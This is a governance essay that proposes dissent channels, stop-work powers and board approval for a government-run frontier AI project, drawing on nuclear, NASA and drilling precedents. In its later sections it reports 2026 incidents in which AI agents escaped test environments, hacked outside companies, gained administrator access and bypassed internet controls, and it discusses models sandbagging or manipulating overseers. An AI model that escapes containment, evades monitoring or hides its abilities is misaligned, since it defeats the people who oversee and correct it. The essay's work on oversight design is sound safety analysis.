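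A submitter normally has to discuss the problem with management first. She then files a form describing the agency's position, her own view, the likely consequences if the agency rejects it, and some alternatives. She rates the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low, and she can list people she would like on the review panel.

The panel normally has three members, one from the submitter's list. The chair is a senior executive or senior adviser, normally from a different office. The chair can never be the submitter's supervisor or her supervisor's supervisor, and no member should have authority over her. As far as possible, the agency also leaves out anyone who helped form the disputed position or has a conflict of interest.

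The panel first writes a summary of the issues and asks the submitter to agree to it, which makes the panel less likely to answer a different question from the one she raised. Members then review records, interview people and, for specialized problems, consult experts outside the agency. They should ignore the submitter's qualifications and motives. This is a good rule for a government-run AI project, where reviewers would be tempted to dismiss a dissenter as a known pessimist about AI.

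The director of the office that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision. The panel's report does not bind the director, who must give the submitter a written decision with reasons that an independent reader could follow. The submitter still has to carry out any work the decision requires of her. Under the 2023 directive, the agency aimed to finish within 135 business days, or about six months:

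| Step | Who acts | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the dissent | Program manager and director of the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
| Trying to settle it informally | Program manager, submitter and decision-maker | 10 |
| Choosing the panel | Program manager, Office of Enforcement, decision-maker and submitter | 10 |
| Reviewing the evidence and reporting | Panel | 75 |
| Issuing a written decision | Office director or regional administrator | 30 |

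An employee who disagrees with the outcome has 15 business days to appeal, but contractors cannot appeal. The agency's executive director for operations hears most appeals, and the commissioners hear those from offices that report directly to them. Appeals had a target of 77 business days and did not require a new panel.

Once the case closes, the agency can publish the file if the submitter has asked it to and managers decide the contents can be released. Summaries of public cases also appear in a weekly public report. A classified project could not copy this practice directly, but it could keep the files for later reviewers with the right clearances.

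In one dispute, NRC staff opposed the agency's decision to let a reactor operate for up to 62 days with only one emergency diesel generator available. The final decision in the case went to the head of the office that regulates reactors, whose own organization had taken the disputed position. *NRC's Decision Making*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out that a dissenter can nominate only one of the review panel's three or more members, so her sympathizers will never be a majority. This is a less serious weakness, because one nominee is probably enough to ensure that somebody on the panel understands the objection, and a panel of her allies would hardly be impartial.

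### Delay, and the changes of March 2026

In July 2013, Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a dissent arguing that the reactors should not operate until their owner showed they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his argument in May 2014 and his appeal that September, and the reactors ran throughout. The NRC may well have been right about the earthquakes, but a 14-month review is of little use against an imminent danger, and a frontier AI project could train and replace a model in that time.

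Complaints about delay were also common inside the NRC. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the agency's dissent procedures from surveys, written comments and interviews. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to check the other concerns.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, depending on the significance of the issue. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) attributes the change partly to a law and an executive order that press the agency to work faster. Reviewers will now set aside their other duties until they finish a case, instead of fitting dissents in around normal work. Two trials took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, which historically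 took 59 business days.

The agency will also use a new screening tool to rank each dissent by safety significance and devote more resources to the serious ones. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many past dissents were "not all that safety significant". Ranking dissents this way is sensible for reactors, where engineers have decades of data on what matters. It would be riskier for AI, because someone would have to judge how dangerous a strange test result is before anyone has investigated it, for example when an evaluator suspects that a model is sandbagging and looks safer than it is.

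### What happened to people who dissented

NRC staff use the two dissent procedures about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Low numbers could mean that staff usually resolve disagreements informally, or that they are afraid to file. Harrison accepted that the count can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it does not show whether the process works.

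The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General noted in a 2000 audit that agency reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found staff afraid of reprisal. In the 1994 survey, some employees said that filing a dissent was "suicidal to your career".

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of people who had filed objections. Three quarters said they had received poor performance reviews afterward, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

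Government Executive reports that the inspector general substantiated several of the claims about performance reviews. The NRC's later study of reprisal, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), gives a more precise account of an earlier audit of non-concurrences. Several people's ratings fell right after they filed, but the inspector general could not show that filing was the cause. An audit could not be expected to find much more, because a manager who wants to punish a dissenter through a performance review can usually find something else to criticize.

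The results also come from very few people. The NRC blacked out the results for people who had filed differing professional opinions, arguing that the group was so small that even percentages could reveal who had answered. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, obtained the full page from a confidential source and inferred from the percentages that about nine of them answered the 2013 survey. Everyone in this group who answered the 2016 survey reported negative consequences, but he conceded that there may have been only one respondent. The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* repeats the 2016 result as "every single respondent", which suggests a larger group.

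Surveys of the whole workforce are better evidence, and they show improvement. In the reprisal study, NRC reported that 77 percent of employees in 2015 thought it was safe to speak up, compared with 45 percent in 1998. But a fifth had heard within the past year of someone suffering a negative reaction for dissenting. About 15 percent would not have used either formal procedure, and 82 percent of those gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

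The study found only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years. It suggested several reasons why people might not report it, including that the inspector general could refer a complaint back to the managers it concerned. Reprisal is not limited to the NRC. *Blowing the Whistle*, a report by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears civil servants' employment appeals, compared government-wide surveys from 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of the people who believed they had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing also perceived threats or reprisal.

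Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisal against civil servants, has said it is "untested" whether the whistleblower statutes cover the use of dissent channels. An agency can therefore encourage people to file dissents without anyone being certain that the law protects them from reprisal.

### The Energy Department and its contractors

The Energy Department has its own differing professional opinion process, under Order 442.2. Its scope is narrower than the NRC's, covering technical concerns about the environment, safety and health. Both federal and contractor employees can use it, which is essential because contractors make up most of the department's workforce. The Dissenter, drawing on POGO's research, puts their number at more than 95,000 out of nearly 110,000 people.

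Employees with formal access to a dissent procedure may still be afraid to use it. POGO warned that the department's laboratory contractors have a well-documented history of retaliating against employees who speak up, and that this may deter others. A contractor's employee who disputes a federal decision also risks annoying her employer's only important customer, much as Morton Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch.

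A government-run AI project modeled on the national laboratories would probably employ most of its evaluators through a contractor. If it copied the NRC's rule on appeals, most of them would be unable to appeal. The project would also have to define safety and health more broadly than usual. Otherwise, a manager could argue that a model's performance on a cyberattack test is a programmatic question and that the dissent process covers only hazards such as radiation leaks.

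### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

A dissent procedure starts only after an employee decides to object formally, whereas an independent reporting line should let safety staff get information and ask decision-makers questions without objecting first. NASA learned this difference from the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*.

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for imagery, none of which succeeded. Mission managers looked for a requirement for the photographs, couldn't find one, and ended the effort. On February 1, the damaged wing let in hot gas during reentry, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

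The engineers needed the photographs to show how badly the foam had damaged the wing, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for photographs. The board said that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that Boisjoly and Lund had described after Challenger.

The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or program cost. The authority would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and alone grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. The power to define anomalies would have mattered before both accidents, because managers had come to treat foam strikes and O-ring damage as familiar maintenance problems.

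NASA set up a version of this authority under its chief engineer in 2005 and soon revised it. Under the revision, a program manager controls cost and schedule, while separate technical authorities cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and crew health. These authorities have their own funding and their own reporting line to the head of the agency. They are less independent than the board had proposed, because the engineers still work at the NASA centers that run the programs. However, a program manager can no longer cut the budget of the program's reviewers.

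NASA also gave its staff a formal way to dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or register a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly document the facts and their positions and take the dispute to the next level of management. The dissenter can keep appealing as far as the NASA administrator. Joint documentation prevents a middle manager from softening the objection before passing it up.

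An early test came in June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight after Columbia. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, both recorded that the shuttle was not ready to fly because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He argued partly that a delay would increase schedule pressure as the fleet's 2010 retirement approached. O'Connor and Scolese did not take the matter further because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. The shuttle launched on July 4 and returned safely.

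The process was much better than in 1986, though a safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right. As head of the agency, he heard the objection from the people making it and accepted the risk under his own name. The case also shows the limit of an independent reporting line inside an agency. The line ended with an official who was responsible for both schedule and safety, and nobody inside NASA could overrule him.

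There is little systematic evidence on how well NASA's dissent procedure works. Harrison found that the agency measured it only through questions in its safety culture surveys. He noted that NASA let people dissent anonymously and had an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps settle disputes. He recommended that the NRC appoint its own ombudsman.

### What AI companies offer their staff

Some AI companies already have reporting procedures that the government could build on if it nationalized their work. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and it runs a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. As of July 2025, it was the only one of six leading developers to have published its whistleblowing policy. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report possible violations to a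 designated officer, with a route to the board of directors.

These channels mainly exist to detect misconduct or broken promises. An evaluator can use them to report that the company skipped a required test. They are much less useful if the company ran the test but, in her view, misread the result, because no independent panel has to examine the data. The monthly updates that SB 53 guarantees to anonymous reporters in California can also contain much less than a reasoned technical answer.

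A company that became a classified contractor could keep its hotline for ordinary complaints, but a hotline operator or outside director without the right clearance could not lawfully receive the contents of a classified test. An agency laboratory would probably replace the company's policies with federal personnel rules. Either way, staff could lose their existing reporting channels on the day the project began, unless the government had replacements ready. The contract or order that created the project would be a natural place to require those replacements.

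### Anonymity on a monitored network

People who fear reprisal may prefer to dissent anonymously, and POGO wants agencies to let them. POGO's *New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short* also urges agencies to allow appeals and to publish how often people use each channel and whether users report retaliation.

A classified project would struggle to offer anonymity to staff who raise safety concerns. Since 2012, federal standards have required agencies to monitor individual users' activity on classified networks to guard against insiders who steal secrets. The monitoring software can capture keystrokes, screens and file transfers. A project whose model weights would be worth billions of dollars to a foreign state could not reasonably switch it off, but the same records would show who opened a set of test results and who then wrote a memo about them.

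The 2011 executive order behind these programs forbids agencies from using them to deter or detect lawful disclosures protected by whistleblower statutes or by similar regulations and policies. The project could therefore bring dissents within this exemption by writing its dissent procedure into a formal policy that expressly protects submitters. It should also deny managers access to the monitoring records and log each search that security staff make of a dissenter's activity. These steps would make it harder for a manager to find a dissenter through the security system, though they would not make her anonymous.

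The NRC offers confidentiality instead of full anonymity. An employee can give an unsigned dissent to a manager or to the program manager, who submits it as the employee's surrogate and passes information between the employee and the panel. Under the directive, the NRC does not process fully anonymous dissents, and it warns that a surrogate may be unable to keep the employee's identity secret. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government AI project to have surrogates represent dissenters during the proceedings.

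In a small compartment, a surrogate would conceal the author's name but probably not her identity. If three of a model's four testers have told the manager that the scores are fine, he can identify the dissenter by elimination. Even in a workforce of thousands, the NRC thought a few percentages in its own blacked-out survey could expose people. The surrogate would also have to relay detailed questions about test design to the author, and her answers would tend to give her away.

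Surrogates could still be useful if they did more than relay messages. A senior scientist who argued the case in her own name would have less to lose than a junior evaluator, and managers would find it harder to treat the objection as a personal quarrel. She would need access to the compartment before any dispute arose, or the manager could block the dissent by questioning her need-to-know. The project should appoint a few surrogates in advance and clear them for every model. This would slightly increase the number of people who could leak information, but that risk seems acceptable.

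The project could also make dissent routine by requiring every evaluator, before each major stage of training, to record whether they agree with the safety conclusions and why. Nobody would then have to volunteer as an objector, and a manager could not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the team was unanimous. Because the evaluators' names would be visible, this would help most where the people reading the forms did not control the evaluators' promotions.

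### What a procedure needs to change decisions

Harrison found broad agreement within the NRC that the agency would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. This attitude toward employees is admirable, but a project working on dangerous models should want more from a dissent procedure than a formal hearing. If a procedure has never changed a decision, the objections may all have been mistaken, or decision-makers may have heard them without seriously considering them.

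Deadlines should require the project to answer a dissent before it takes the step that the dissenter thinks is dangerous. A review target of 21 business days is useless if the model finishes training in ten. Whether work stops during the review is a separate question. The NRC's recent trials suggest that short reviews are feasible when reviewers have no other work. Reviewers also need to be on call, because a project cannot recruit and clear three experts in a fortnight.

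Reviewers outside the chain of command need the power to gather evidence as well as read it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing them from an internal audit team. The Columbia engineers had plenty of analysis but no photographs, and a panel that could see only the test results a manager chose would be in much the same position. The panel should be able to order new tests and take enough computing power from the training run to carry them out.

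The written answer to a dissent matters mainly because of who has to sign it. At the Food and Drug Administration, according to Harrison, a decision-maker who rejects a reviewer's recommendation has to write a memo explaining why. An AI project should go further and send the dissent, the panel's report and the answer to whoever approves the next stage of training. Someone other than the manager whose decision is in dispute should write the answer, and it should have to explain why the evidence supports safety.

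Managers could object to the amount of paperwork, but that is not a good reason to have no dissent procedure. An AI project would probably receive more dissents than the NRC does, because frontier models constantly produce odd results. The NRC receives only ten cases a year, though, and a project could reject repeated dissents that contained no new evidence, as the NRC does. It could also try to settle disputes informally first. The workload would still be worth monitoring.

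Even a fast panel would be too slow if a model were already trying to copy itself out of the laboratory. For such cases, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. The government established it in 1959, and in its first year it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. In the version described in 1979, any government official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it to its final recipients. An AI project would have to let contractors write messages too, and make sure the agency forwarded even warnings it found unconvincing.

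In the running case, the evaluator could not use the NRC's process yet, because it covers only positions in a signed document and her manager has only told her that the scores were noise. She should ask him to put his conclusion in writing, or refuse to sign off on the test report if he sends her a draft. A panel could then consider whether low scores from a model that may recognize tests are good evidence of safety, and order further training on similar tasks to see whether its scores suddenly jump. Under the NRC's old timetable, the model would probably be finished before the panel reported. Under the new one, she might get an answer in two to four weeks. If she worked for a contractor, she could not appeal a rejection.

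## Who can stop a training run, and for how long

An evaluator who thinks a model will become dangerous this week needs the training run to stop before a panel answers her dissent, while people are still arguing about the evidence. A right of refusal would only let her stop her own work. Stop-work authority would let her halt an activity, including other people's part in it. A power of approval lets its holder, usually an official or a board, prevent a project from moving to its next stage.

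Refusal achieves little in AI. If an evaluator declines to run tomorrow's tests, the training continues with less testing.

### What the law lets workers refuse or halt

In June 1974 a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool appliance plant in Ohio fell to his death through a wire-mesh screen that hung above the factory floor. Twelve days later, two of his colleagues refused an order to work on the screen. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company gave them written reprimands.

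In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Labor Department regulation that bars employers from punishing a worker who refuses a task in good faith because he reasonably fears death or serious injury. The protection applies only if there is too little time to call in safety inspectors and the worker has, where possible, asked the employer to fix the danger. A separate regulation gives federal civil servants a similar right.

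The Court stressed that this right was modest. The workers could not order Whirlpool to repair the screen or to clear other people away from it. A worker also risked dismissal if a court later found his fear unreasonable. Hastings-Woodhouse draws the same limit for AI, where such a right would let a contractor stop her own work but not halt the project.

The Energy Department's worker-safety rule, 10 CFR Part 851, adds a right to stop work for contractors' employees at the department's sites, which would include evaluators on a project run like a national laboratory. They may stop work when they discover employees facing imminent danger or another serious hazard, as long as they follow the contractor's approved procedures. The rule concerns dangers to workers, so an evaluator could stop work over a gas leak in the server hall. If she found instead that the model was hiding an ability to write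 cyberattacks, she would have to argue, somewhat implausibly, that it endangered her colleagues.

The offshore drilling rule comes closer to what an AI project would need. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates drilling in federal waters, issued it in 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Operators must give everyone on a rig the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The danger can be significant harm to the environment, so a worker can stop a job that threatens only the coastline. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

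An AI project could copy most of this by adding loss of control over a model to the list of harms. But it should change who authorizes the restart, because the operator designates the person with ultimate work authority, and that person is generally also responsible for finishing the well.

### Why nobody stopped the Macondo well

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon could stop unsafe jobs under the stop-work policies of both Transocean, which owned the rig, and BP, which had hired it to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Nobody used that authority in the hours before the well blew out on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people.

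That evening the crew ran a negative-pressure test to check whether the cement at the bottom of the well would keep out oil and gas. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for anything flowing in. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it kept climbing, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A member of the rig's crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up pressed on the fluid below. A BP supervisor wanted another test, using a separate pipe called the kill line. Nothing flowed from the kill line, so the group accepted the result, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 pounds per square inch.

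The presidential commission on the spill found that neither company had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. Experts whom its staff consulted dismissed the bladder theory.

Fear may have played some part. In a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks earlier, 46 percent felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the account of the test suggests a simpler reason why nobody used their stop-work authority. By the end of the discussion, the people in the room had convinced each other that they didn't have an emergency.

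A power of approval might have worked better. A written rule against replacing the heavy drilling fluid with seawater until both pipes showed zero pressure would have stopped the job even if no one felt alarmed.

### How workers use the power

Hastings-Woodhouse's main industrial example is Toyota, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord if they suspect a quality or safety problem. She describes the stop as automatic, but a pull usually summons a team leader first, and the line stops only if the leader and the worker can't solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, and workers get used to making them.

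John Shook helped Toyota set up a joint factory with General Motors in California in the 1980s. In *How to Change a Culture* (2010), he recalls that the Americans were surprised and asked whether Toyota really meant to give the factory's workers the right to stop the line, and Toyota replied that it meant to give them an obligation to do so.

Other workplaces have found the habit hard to copy. The title of a 2018 study by Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, *'We can stop work, but then nothing gets done,'* sums up the usual complaint. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (2021), found that crews mostly handle hazards by adjusting how they do a job, and seldom treat stopping as a separate decision. Both studies are qualitative, so they don't measure how many accidents stop-work programs prevent.

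An AI evaluator could also request steps short of a halt, such as cutting off the model's access to tools or holding back the next batch of training tasks while she reruns a test. A project should let staff order these smaller steps on their own authority, because they will probably use them far more often than a halt.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Under her 2025 proposal, any technician could call a halt, but only senior people could approve a restart. The proposal draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, though she doesn't say how many, and nobody has tried it yet.

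The project would first define intolerable risk thresholds, the capability levels beyond which development must stop until it has effective safeguards. Staff would have to report capabilities that were still well below those thresholds. A technician could also halt a run over other signs of extreme and imminent risk, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment or becoming persuasive enough to manipulate its overseers.

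| When | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Any member of the technical staff | Tells a designated point of contact to halt the run |
| Within the hour | Whoever called the halt | Sends a written justification to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams |
| Within several more hours, if the threat seems credible | Increasingly senior staff | Take the matter to the board and a designated senior official in the executive branch |
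| If nobody has resolved the concern at a lower level | The board | Decides whether to restart or extend the halt |

The point of contact is in effect a duty officer. Senior staff would take turns in the post and would avoid interacting with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The officer should carry out any halt the technician requests and leave others to judge whether it was justified, because someone kept away from the model is badly placed to judge the evidence. If the officer could refuse, the technician would have only a right to ask. There should also be a deputy to cover while the officer is asleep.

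The President could also order a halt, perhaps because a foreign government had threatened to attack. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centers cut off from outside networks for security. That rules out a remote off switch, so the President's order would go through the same duty officer.

A civilian-led board of technical experts, created by Congress, would hold the power of approval. The proposal's closest model for the board's membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The President nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them. The AI board's decisions, by contrast, would bind the project. Its members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff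 as contractors on site.

The board would vote at several checkpoints in the life of each model:

- before the main training begins
- after it ends, but before the further training that shapes the model's behavior
- before staff use the model internally, for example to speed up research
- before the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power

At each one the technical teams would have to present a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, whereas the *Challenger* and *Columbia* engineers had to prove danger. Inconclusive tests would count against going ahead.

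Passing a checkpoint or resuming training after a pause would take a supermajority. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members would have to agree, so two could block a restart. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model before the project is ready to train it. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary and that the project should plan for them.

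The weakest part of the design is probably the board's independence. Its members would need real expertise in catastrophic AI risk, which is scarce and hard to certify, and a President who disliked their votes might replace them. The proposal cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model for appointments, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its five commissioners, who said he was given no cause. Making the board's votes binding by statute doesn't help much if members expect to lose their jobs over them.

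### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2.50 an hour each, so halting it for an hour costs $250,000. Suppose also that 500 staff can halt the run, and each does so wrongly once every 50 years on average. The project would then have ten false alarms a year.

If each false alarm lasts an hour, the yearly cost is $2.5 million, and the power to halt would pay for itself if it raised the yearly chance of averting a $1 billion loss by 0.25 percentage points. If each lasts a day, the cost rises to $60 million and the required improvement to 6 percentage points. The number of false alarms is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how quickly someone can clear them.

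Hastings-Woodhouse's design is ambiguous here. She wants the project to resolve concerns below board level where it can, but she also asks for a safety case and a supermajority before training resumes. No board could assemble, read a safety case and vote within the hour. The project would do better to let the risk monitoring team clear an obvious false alarm on its own, and to involve the board only in halts that last longer than, say, a day. The technician who called the halt should be able to appeal to the board if she thinks the team cleared the alarm too quickly.

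The example's main limitation is probably that it assumes a loss of only $1 billion, since people who worry about frontier AI mostly have something much worse in mind. For a $100 billion loss, the required improvements fall to 0.0025 and 0.06 percentage points. The example also leaves out the costs of staff time, losing ground to a rival and investigating the alarm, which would raise the required improvements.

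It also treats false alarms as independent, but one badly worded test could alarm 20 evaluators on the same morning, although they would all be halting the same run. The false alarm rate also depends on how managers react. If they punish the first person who wrongly halts a run, there will be fewer false alarms but also fewer justified halts.

### Sabotage, rivals and pause requests

A spy or a disgruntled employee could call halts just to slow the project down. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges this risk and argues that requiring senior approval for halts longer than an hour would reduce it. The invented figures support her argument, since a saboteur who stopped the run for an hour every week would waste $13 million a year and have to give his name and a written reason 52 times. Someone with that kind of access could do far more harm by copying the model's weights or quietly corrupting its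 training data.

It would be sensible to require anyone who has called several halts without evidence to get a colleague's agreement before calling another. Managers shouldn't decide when that restriction applies, because they could use it to limit a persistent critic's power to stop a run.

Competition with other countries is a more serious objection, though mainly to long pauses. A country would not lose an AI race by pausing for an hour, but it could plausibly fall behind if the board refused to approve a restart for six months. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that fear of being overtaken may tempt the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. She proposes confining the board, as far as possible, to technical safety, while a separate division tracks foreign progress and plans the diplomacy. If a long pause became necessary, the United States would tell China, ideally with verifiable evidence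 of the danger, and seek a treaty.

This division of labor seems right, but it won't remove the pressure. She concedes that worries about adversaries could influence board members' tolerance for risk. The treaty also seems unlikely while Jay Clayton, who heads the government's AI task force, rejects a pause. But at least some of the people who do the work want the option of a pause. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 1,000 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta suggested that society "may need the option to buy time".

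If the project considers an immediate halt too risky, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff instead submit pause requests to the internal compliance or risk monitoring teams, who would have to review them within a short period. This makes sabotage harder, but the run continues during the review. Whether that delay is tolerable depends on how fast a model could become uncontrollable. She considers a takeoff within hours or minutes speculative, but notes that nobody has thoroughly refuted it.

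It would be a reasonable compromise for a stop request to halt the training run after half an hour unless reviewers rejected it first. Reviewers could still stop an obvious saboteur, and nobody could defeat a request by ignoring it.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI adopted a rule much like this in August 2026. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a post from OpenAI (2026), announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI calls these abilities critical if a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

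The company stopped different activities at different times. The table is based on that post, two later ones, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and press reports of the company's September incident. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding it for success.

| Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | What allowed a restart |
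|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face hack in July | Use of frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access | A more limited, secure way to run code, then a review of each workload |
| The hack and the Astra results | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and attack testing |
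| The Astra results on August 7 | Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Moving each workload to an environment that met them |
| The hack and the Astra results | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements, in place by August 28 |
| An agent's route to the internet on September 20 | The affected run, permanently, then other training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Closing the gap and further attack testing, with work resuming on October 1 |

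OpenAI's three posts attribute the decisions to "we" without naming an official or a board that made them, and they don't describe any halt called by an individual employee. As far as the posts show, the company made these decisions after the danger had become obvious.

Staff had seen signs of trouble earlier. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's technical report, an OpenAI team noticed on several occasions, including in late May, that agents were communicating through a message board. The team decided not to interfere, halt work or tell its superiors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI conceded in the technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This looks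 like the Macondo test, where people saw the anomaly and carried on.

The August rule is meant to remove that choice. Automated detectors watch the models' internal activity, and more powerful systems investigate anything suspicious. If they identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring takes a lot of computing, roughly 20 percent as much as the inference it covers (inference is the running of a model, as opposed to training it).

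The September incident showed how hard such a rule is to follow. During a training task, an agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network controls and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion over whether it should have been stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

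Two and a half hours is much better than the weeks that passed before July, but it is still five times the August limit, even though the company had spent the summer preparing for this sort of event. A government project should therefore rehearse its halts and give one named person on each shift the duty to act when the automatic stop fails.

The incident also shows why a safety case is useful. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Because the company had written down the first assumption, it could tell at once that its argument for continuing had failed, and it had a fairly clear idea of what to repair.

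Training resumed 11 days after the pause began. A pause of that length would cost $66 million on the invented cluster. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes moving models into offline environments and using other AI agents to attack the barriers. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, those agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The company patched the flaws before resuming. Its disclosure of the flaws is decent evidence that the testing was serious, since a company testing only for show would be unlikely to publicize them.

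But OpenAI assessed its own security overhaul. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organizations, had found other vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, restarting training would have required a vote by people who didn't work for the developer.

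In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Lau and colleagues write that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

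Anthropic was more reluctant to stop a whole model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but dropped the commitment in February. Anthropic needed no outside approval to drop it. A government project that wanted its staff to rely on a halt rule would need to put the rule in a statute, or at least somewhere the project's managers could not change it.

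### What a federal kill switch would add

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill on July 23 that would let the government order a shutdown. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, they present the bill as a safeguard against AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order,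 or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The bill would do very little for a government-run project. It covers operators that make a model available to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so an agency laboratory that sold nothing would not be covered. It does not list training runs among the things a company must be able to stop, though the Secretary could argue that ending one was a "proportionate" response to an incident. It also gives employees no power to halt anything, so an engineer would have to persuade the Secretary that an incident had already occurred.

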